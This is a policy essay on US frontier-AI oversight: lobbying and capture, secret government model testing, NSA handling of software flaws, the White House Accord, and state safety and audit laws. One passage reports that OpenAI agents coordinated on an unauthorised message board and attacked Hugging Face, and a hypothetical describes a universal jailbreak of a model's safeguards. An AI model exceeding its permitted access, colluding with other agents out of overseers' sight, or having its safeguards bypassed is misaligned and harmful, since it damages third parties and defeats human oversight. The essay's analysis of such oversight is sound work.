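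Voluntary promises can also shape later laws. Wei's interviewees worried that Anthropic's safety policy and the commitments companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 would set the agenda for regulation. One said large companies may want a law to require what they already do, since such a law would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. In 2026, developers proposed scales for grading jailbreaks, which raise a similar concern. If governments adopt one, the companies will have helped decide how bad a flaw must be before officials act.

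Testers depend on developers for models, internal records and sometimes computing power. A developer can benefit from this dependence without threatening anyone. For example, an official may find an embarrassing but minor flaw while hoping to see the company's next three models before release. Keeping quiet might do more for public safety than publishing, so even an honest official could choose it. But if every tester reasons this way, companies will get gentler public reports than they deserve. The risk is greatest where testing is voluntary and the tester is poorly funded, as with CAISI.

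Companies also decide what to tell outsiders, a practice that came up in 9 of the 17 interviews. One expert gave the example of OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, than it had about earlier models. Another complained that companies prefer to argue over technical details because they have more data and can produce more of it. Ordinary citizens may have useful views on how much risk is acceptable, but they can't take part in an argument about benchmark scores.

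People who move between government and industry take knowledge and contacts with them. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. In Washington, Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Neither case proves that the move changed a rule. Governments also need people who have built these systems, and one interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to industry.

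Research funding was a more common worry, raised in 10 of the interviews. University researchers often need a company's computers to study large models, which may steer them towards projects the company finds useful. Funding can also shift the balance of published papers without changing anybody's mind. Suppose five researchers think voluntary rules are enough and five disagree, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company's funding lets the first five publish two each, two thirds of the papers will support voluntary rules, even though every researcher is sincere and the experts are still evenly split.

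### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured by industry, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They mostly feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

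The study is now useful mainly as history. No general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU at the time, so the experts were predicting how companies would behave once there were rules. The counts also measure how often experts mentioned each channel rather than how well it works. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and donations in 4, but a rarely mentioned channel could still decide an important vote.

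American federal agencies usually have to invite public comments when they write rules. Wealthy companies could flood an agency with technical material that nobody else has time to check, which scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

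Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Among comments of the same length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. The 38 commenters who made more than half of all self-citations included universities and campaign groups as well as companies.

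These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with evidence in public comments, but they don't show that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has other advantages, including lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress, and they couldn't measure what effect any comment had on officials. A company's unpublished data might also persuade an official without adding to the number of citations. And the business group covers every kind of company that commented, so we may learn little from it about the handful that build frontier models. If those companies can speak to officials directly, they may put little evidence in public comments because they make their case elsewhere.

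In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture. They searched for these patterns in 100 news articles about the final EU AI Act talks and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. Among the most common were companies breaking or stretching existing laws on privacy, copyright, labour and competition, and claims that regulation stifles innovation.

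The study usefully describes how companies argue and behave, but it can't show how often capture happens. The researchers chose articles about events where lobbying was likely, and reporters write more about conflict than about compliance. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may be wrong, self-interested or both, but the argument isn't capture unless it leads to a worse rule.

The evidence is more specific for the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could contribute. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that developers had separate workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. This is good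 evidence of unequal access, but showing capture would also require tracing particular changes to the developers' requests and explaining why the earlier wording was better for the public. Developers didn't get everything they wanted either, and Meta refused to sign the finished code.

### The order Trump declined to sign

A draft of Executive Order 14409 leaked and reporters traced many of the conversations around it, so its drafting can be examined closely. On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

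David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned the president that morning. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order. But the night before, he had begun to warn that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House, with support from economic advisers and the vice president's staff.

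Both men dispute at least part of this. Musk wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary vetting, Kahn reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

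Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review.

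PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) describes the May draft in enough detail to compare the draft with the final text in the Federal Register.

| Provision | Leaked May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
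| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Deadline for the classified benchmark | 60 days | 60 days |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury to set up in 30 days | Treasury to set up in 30 days |

The two versions have the same main provisions, except for the length of the review. *The Washington Post*, which had its own copy of the draft, also found them largely alike, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

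The comparison also corrects some of the reporting. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the cancelled version had stricter requirements. It also says Sacks secured the shorter review and a voluntary framework, and that he and another adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause on licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and included that clause, so if Sacks won those points, he did so before the cancellation.

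Even so, Sacks called the shorter review "a game changer", according to CyberScoop, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing it as the industry's "latest victory". The reports are good evidence that people with a stake in AI influenced the order. They also make it plausible that developers benefited, since a participating company can release its model up to 60 days sooner.

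It is much less clear that the public lost. A longer review gives testers more time, and UK AISI needed about three months to work through the safeguards on one OpenAI model. But the May draft's 90 days would have come before trusted partners got the model, so hospitals and banks might have had to wait two months longer to start finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that the longer window would be a real drawback and doubted that CAISI had the staff for it. They cite a policy analyst's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took all the time allowed, testers would have about six models to review at once under the May draft and two under the final order. Officials could reasonably have chosen 30 days without hearing from any company.

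The phone calls may also have mattered less than the headlines suggest. Axios reports that Trump himself was not keen on the earlier version, and one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". Most accounts come from unnamed people who had reasons to claim or assign credit. Sacks may have been protecting investments or may sincerely have feared losing to China, and the reporting doesn't show which.

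The leaked draft is also not a neutral starting point, because officials had spent weeks negotiating it and had briefed leading companies on its content before it leaked. If industry's most important success was to keep the order voluntary, a comparison of the two texts would not show it.

The episode does show that access to the president was unequal. Sacks could call Trump on the morning of the ceremony. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president relied on an open letter, signed the same week, which asked him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted government testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The institute has an interest in that result, and a poll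 can't settle which policy is right. Trump signed an order that made neither testing nor government power to block models compulsory.

### Who benefits from talk of capture

Critics who suspect regulatory capture disagree about whether companies want more regulation or less. According to one theory, large developers welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. One of Wei's interviewees replied that these expenses hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A $50 million test would add only 5 percent to that cost. The theory is therefore more convincing for rivals that build smaller models or adapt other people's than for those at the frontier.

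There is also little sign so far that the largest companies mainly use AI regulation in this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges that big technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. Those who lobbied against the May draft wanted less regulation, even though the draft was voluntary.

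Companies don't need a new rule to hurt a rival if they can influence how officials use their existing powers. The June suspension began with a report from Amazon, a competitor of Anthropic. But Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money too, which makes simple sabotage a less convincing explanation. The government's response is also evidence against the idea that the industry controls Washington, since a captured administration would be unlikely to have forced a leading company to withdraw its two best models.

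Accusing others of regulatory capture can itself serve an industry's interests. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some investors and executives, including people at Andreessen Horowitz, who accused their rivals of seeking it. If every proposed rule is a plot by big companies to crush small ones, the safest course seems to be to have no rules, which suits many AI investors. In a more careful version of this argument, Dickinson says that organised companies will shape any special law on technology, so he would rather rely on general laws and the courts.

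But a legislature that does nothing may also be giving the industry what it lobbied for. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Tran and colleagues cite *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, which argues that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. A company might, for example, point to a new technique for making models safer as proof that it needs no regulator.

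Businesses other than AI companies could also influence the rules in their own favor. The private-governance paper warns that AI threatens the income of universities, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, all of which know how to lobby. If a regulator banned a safe and accurate AI tutor to protect private tutoring firms, it would also be serving a private interest at the public's expense, and the AI companies would be right to complain.

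## Secrecy and the government's own misuse of access

A government testing programme can be bad even if lobbyists have no influence over it. If the government runs the programme in secret, outsiders can't tell whether its standard is sensible, and officials can help or hurt a company without explaining why. An agency that finds a weakness in widely used software may also keep it secret and exploit it.

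### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 and had no plans to publish it, Forlini reported. Officials acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but one said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants and the process for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. On 1 September it sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices, arguing that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and that companies shut out of the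 programme can't know why.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The groups ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

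In mid-September the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused all of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

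The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government cited on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

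Officials sent the messages between 25 June and 17 September, about one every three days. The government said it had chosen the partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave it. If it usually chooses partners this way, an organisation that isn't already a developer's customer may have little chance of becoming a trusted partner, even if it maintains a lot of important software.

The government's reasons for secrecy are stronger for some of these records than for others. A customer list is an ordinary commercial secret. For the framework, the government relied partly on an exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the official was being imprecise or the government has classified some of the text since. The government also said it couldn't separate out any part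 that was safe to release. It is difficult to believe that all seven pages are too dangerous for the public, even though showing a document to companies in confidence isn't the same as publishing it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

### Helping or hurting a company

Suppose two rivals submit equally dangerous models on the same day. Officials finish testing one in 10 days and keep the other for the full 30. If each day's lead is worth $2 million in profit, the first company gains $40 million. Outsiders, who see only the release dates, can't tell whether officials had a good reason, such as a flaw that took longer to investigate, or favored the company whose chief executive had praised the president.

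Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of setting companies against each other and of retaliating against AI developers. The group is suing the government, so its account is not neutral. No public evidence shows that officials have used the framework this way, but secrecy would hide much of the evidence if they had. Secrecy also makes it hard for honest officials to show that they have done nothing wrong.

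The government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts is better documented. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited Claude's use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". By mid-June a federal judge had concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

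The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about the contract. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but they can't remove a supplier, and an army needs to know that its equipment will work. Anthropic could answer that no company has to sell a product for every legal use, especially while the law on AI surveillance and weapons is still developing. If the dispute had been only about the contract, the Pentagon could have bought another company's model.

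The "supply chain risk" designation went further. US procurement law uses that term for the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, but this dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a product that worked. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was also trying out Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, which makes it harder to believe that the government feared sabotage.

A label like this can cost a company much more than a lost contract. Suppose a developer earns 1 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon and 30 percent from businesses that also work for the Pentagon. The developer loses 1 percent of its revenue if the Pentagon stops buying, and another 10 percent if a third of those businesses leave because of the label.

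The same government also tests the company's unreleased models and controls its exports. The Brennan Center notes that the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised questions about whether the feud had played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had. Even if they are right, other developers have reason to wonder whether refusing the government as a customer will affect how it regulates them. A court can strike down one penalty, but the government still has other ways to apply pressure.

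### An agency that defends and attacks

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a model it is testing finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the agency's defenders will want the manufacturer to fix it. But a foreign ministry may run the same software, and the agency's spies could use the flaw to read the ministry's messages until someone fixes it.

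Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. In 2017 hackers published an NSA tool for breaking into Microsoft Windows. Others then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

The United States has a procedure for these decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies then have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to them. If they disagree about what to do, the decision goes to a board with members from agencies including Homeland Security, Commerce, the Treasury and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do,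 how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw that was kept secret.

The charter favours disclosing flaws in most cases, but it allows exceptions, including when an agreement with a partner restricts what the government may share. A confidential testing agreement could be written broadly enough to fall under this exception. Government agencies alone also make the final decision, and several of them use such flaws.

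A hypothetical example shows how an agency's interests can distort its decision about whether to keep a flaw secret. Suppose a flaw is worth $10 million a year to the NSA as a source of intelligence. If criminals found it during that year, they would do $200 million of damage, $20 million of it to government systems. Society is better off keeping the flaw secret only if the chance that criminals find it is below 5 percent. An agency that counts only the damage to government systems will keep it secret unless the chance is above 50 percent.

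Frontier AI should push an agency towards disclosing a flaw, because others are more likely to find the same one. If a frontier model finds a flaw easily in January, anyone with a downloaded model might find it by August, based on UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail. But an agency that will soon lose the use of a flaw also has a reason to exploit it immediately and tell the manufacturer later.

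The number of flaws may be an even bigger problem. In its first public figures, the government reported that the process had led it to disclose 39 flaws in 2023, but it didn't say how many it kept secret. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview alone could find tens of thousands. In May, Latta's office (2026) released a letter warning the National Cyber Director that AI could find and exploit flaws at a scale existing processes weren't equipped to handle, and asking for a joint plan with industry to deal with large numbers of disclosures. At that volume, a board that debates each flaw separately would have to automate most decisions, and the public would need to know whether the default was to disclose.

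The White House launched the vulnerability clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, in July. It doesn't remove the conflict, because the NSA doesn't have to send it the flaws that turn up in testing.

AI products themselves have flaws that spies could exploit. CAISI told OpenAI about the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, but an intelligence agency might have preferred to use them against foreign officials. Nobody has shown that the NSA has withheld a flaw it found through confidential access to a model. Still, a developer that submits a model for safety testing has good reason to ask the agency for a written promise to report any flaws it finds in the developer's own product.

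### The testing centre and the White House

CAISI had less reason to keep such secrets, because it is a civilian body and used to publish many of its findings. On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reining it in. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his article, which said officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new testing order into effect.

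Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House that month to let the centre publish as much as possible. His office pointed out that the centre's published research had exposed security weaknesses in China's DeepSeek models, which helped American businesses avoid them. Congress began asking about the pause in August. If the pause was meant to last only until the order took effect, it should have ended around August, when the White House finished the framework. But the centre had still not resumed its safety reports in early November, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

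The halt doesn't seem to have covered everything, since the centre's assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, done jointly with UK AISI, came out after June. If the government publishes the failings of Chinese models but not of American ones, buyers will get a distorted comparison even if every published result is correct.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the government hired a former Anthropic employee as director and fired him within days, a reversal reported in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Removing him could look like another blow against Anthropic or a sensible precaution against letting a developer's former employee judge its models and those of its rivals. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

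The White House has become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre reported informally to a White House office, an arrangement that began after it had become CAISSI.

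Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Other people told the Associated Press that a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and asked an advisory council for a report on AI risks.

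CAISI belongs to a department that the president controls, so it was never independent of the president in the way a court is. The informal reporting line is more worrying because the centre has also stopped publishing. If its testers found a model unsafe and a White House aide changed the conclusion to "acceptable with monitoring", only the people involved would know. Regular, detailed public reports would give outsiders a chance to notice that the conclusion didn't match the results.

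### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director helps build the classified benchmark and also decides which models count as covered. It argues that nobody outside this arrangement has both the expertise and authority to catch a mistake.

Many regulators, such as drug agencies, both write standards and apply them. But drug companies can read the agency's rules and challenge its decisions in court. The NSA keeps its threshold secret, its decisions can't be appealed, and it wants to use the models it classifies.

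A second opinion would help most with errors built into the test. Suppose a model must score 50 to be covered. It could score 60 with good tools, but it scores 45 because the NSA's tools are poor. If the NSA repeats the test with the same tools, it will probably get about 45 again. An outside team with better tools might discover the mistake.

The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, which contractors run for the government, as outside assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services they buy.

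The extra cost looks small compared with what the leading developers earn. If an assessment took 10 people one month, at $30,000 each, checking 12 models a year would cost $3.6 million, more than a third of CAISI's budget. The Federation points out that these centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and contracts with the Pentagon.

Delay is a harder problem. If an assessor needed 10 days after the NSA had finished, that would use up a third of the 30-day review. The assessor could work at the same time as the NSA, but would then need its own access to the model, which would give thieves another target. Assessors could instead check the benchmark itself twice a year and retest a few models after release. They would catch a faulty test without slowing every launch, but they would catch an unfair decision about a particular company only if they happened to retest its model.

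Outside assessors would also depend on the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that these centres rely on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency, which is supposed to let them give objective advice. But the Pentagon sponsors the centres on the Federation's list, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre could correct a technical error, but it is a poor choice for judging whether the NSA had let a wish for early access influence a decision.

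A sponsor outside the Pentagon would reduce this conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. The centre would take time to build, and Commerce has its own interests, since it promotes American technology and used export controls against Anthropic. Neither kind of centre would solve the secrecy problem unless it could tell Congress when it disagreed with the agency.

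The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and wouldn't delay any model, because NIST would write the criteria once and update them occasionally. The criteria might, for example, cover anyone who maintains software used by more than 100 hospitals. A volunteer project could then qualify without being a large customer of an AI company. Officials would still have discretion if 500 organisations qualified and the developer could support only 100, but a rejected applicant could at least ask why a less suitable organisation got in.

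### What the government could publish

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a developer can safely disclose about a serious security failure. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The same day, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack.

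Whether the government should publish something depends largely on what an attacker could do with it. The table applies this test to the information at issue in the American disputes.

| Information | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and deadlines of a review, and its legal basis | Yes | They reveal nothing about any model's weaknesses, and the EU publishes its own procedure |
| Participating developers | Yes | Several have already said publicly that they cooperate |
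| Criteria for trusted partners | Yes | Applicants need them, and they don't reveal who has access |
| Names of trusted partners | Only with their consent | Hackers could target them to reach the model, but totals for each industry would be safe |
| Exact test tasks and passing score | No | Developers could train a model to stay just below the threshold |
| A model's overall results | Yes, after urgent repairs | Customers need them, and they don't explain how to carry out an attack |
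| Details of a software flaw | After users have had time to install the repair | Attackers could use them before then |
| Number of flaws found, reported and kept | Yes, as yearly totals | A total doesn't reveal where any flaw is |

The yearly totals would be especially useful for overseeing the NSA. Suppose it announced that its tests of AI models had found 400 flaws in other companies' software, and that it had reported 390 and kept 10 secret. A foreign government would learn almost nothing about how to find those 10. If the agency kept 100 secret the following year, Congress would know to ask why.

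## Arrangements that use industry expertise and limit industry control

Publishing more about government testing would help outsiders spot bad decisions. But the people making those decisions still need to understand the models, and those who know most about a model work for its developer. Governments and scholars have come up with several ways to use that knowledge without letting companies set their own terms.

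These arrangements are easier to compare using a hypothetical case in which a developer wants to release a model that is very good at hacking. Its safeguards stop amateurs, but experts the company hired to attack them found a universal jailbreak after eight hours. The managers think eight hours is good enough for release. Each arrangement gives different people a chance to disagree with the managers.

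### A promise to the president

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

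The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each company is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. It also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

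The deadlines let a company hire its auditor and agree on the scope of the audit a month before its standards are due, so it can then write standards it already knows it will meet. The Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, warns in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

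In the hypothetical case, the managers decide how long their safeguards should hold. If they choose five hours, the auditor can truthfully report that the controls work as intended. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The company pays for the audit, and none of the four layers makes the results public.

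Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. The commission polices deceptive claims by businesses, and a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might be breaking the law. So a public promise can have some legal force if an official is willing to bring a case.

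The Accord's main advantage is speed, since six companies accepted outside audits without waiting for Congress. Its text mentions that laws or regulations might follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. If Amodei is right, a statute could be modeled on the companies' choices this winter, which makes the missing definitions more important.

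### Holding companies to their published rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and a later Illinois law as versions of a single template.

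The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects its models' weights. This is a clever use of industry expertise, because the developer writes the standard and the law makes it binding. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The developer pays for all of this work.

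Whether the hypothetical release is legal depends on what the company promised in its framework. If the company promised that safeguards would withstand ten hours of expert attack, the release is illegal, but if it promised only five hours, the release is legal. If it promised "robust protection", a court would struggle to decide. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to promise little or to be vague.

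Publicity discourages weak commitments. A journalist or a hospital choosing between two models can see that one developer promises five hours and another promises twenty. A determined company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

Neither state requires an outside check. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates wanted compulsory audits in both laws but didn't get them. Only the attorney general can enforce each state's law, so a hospital harmed by the release couldn't sue under it. The attorney general would also have to learn that the company broke its promise, probably from an employee, so California's whistleblower protection is very important.

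The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of early 2026. A fine of that size wouldn't persuade a company to run a $50 million test, even if the company were certain to be caught skipping it. Most of the incentive would have to come from bad publicity and the fear of losing customers.

### Adding an outside auditor

Illinois's SB 315 keeps this template and adds the independent audit it lacked. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, assess the company's internal controls and describe every departure from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and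 the state's emergency agency. Failing to get an audit can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The auditor can see much more than the public. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, though it may set security conditions. A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly also required frameworks to cover the dangers of a company's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight, so an auditor could examine risks that customers would not see.

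Suppose the company promised ten hours and released the model anyway. The auditor would read the attack team's report, find the eight-hour jailbreak and record the breach, even if no employee had spoken up. But if the company had promised only five hours, it would pass, because the audit tests whether the company kept its promise. An auditor who thought five hours was reckless would have no clear ground for a finding.

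An annual audit is also slow. A model released in February might not appear in a report until the following year, and the company may have replaced it more than once by then. The auditor can't delay a launch either. The audit is most useful for finding lasting problems, such as a security team that never has enough staff to run the tests in the framework.

### When the audited company pays

The Illinois law and the Accord both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. According to a fact sheet from the software reseller Carahsoft, the Illinois law bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. That would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor would still want to be rehired the next year.

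The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

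Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent teams measured again and found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

For plants in the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and accurate auditors earned more in the second year. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were more honest in the new one. The problem was therefore mostly the incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors would not have solved it.

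The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Its repeated measurements are also hard to copy for AI. Two careful technicians measuring dust from the same chimney will get similar readings, but two expert teams might take three hours and twelve hours to break the same safeguards, even if both report honestly. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. It wouldn't achieve much with seven developers and three qualified firms, two of which also advise developers.

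Central payment of auditors would be easier to copy. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to Levi and colleagues. Lawmakers could pay the auditors from the same fund and let the state choose them. The companies would still bear the cost, but an auditor who reported problems wouldn't risk losing the next contract.

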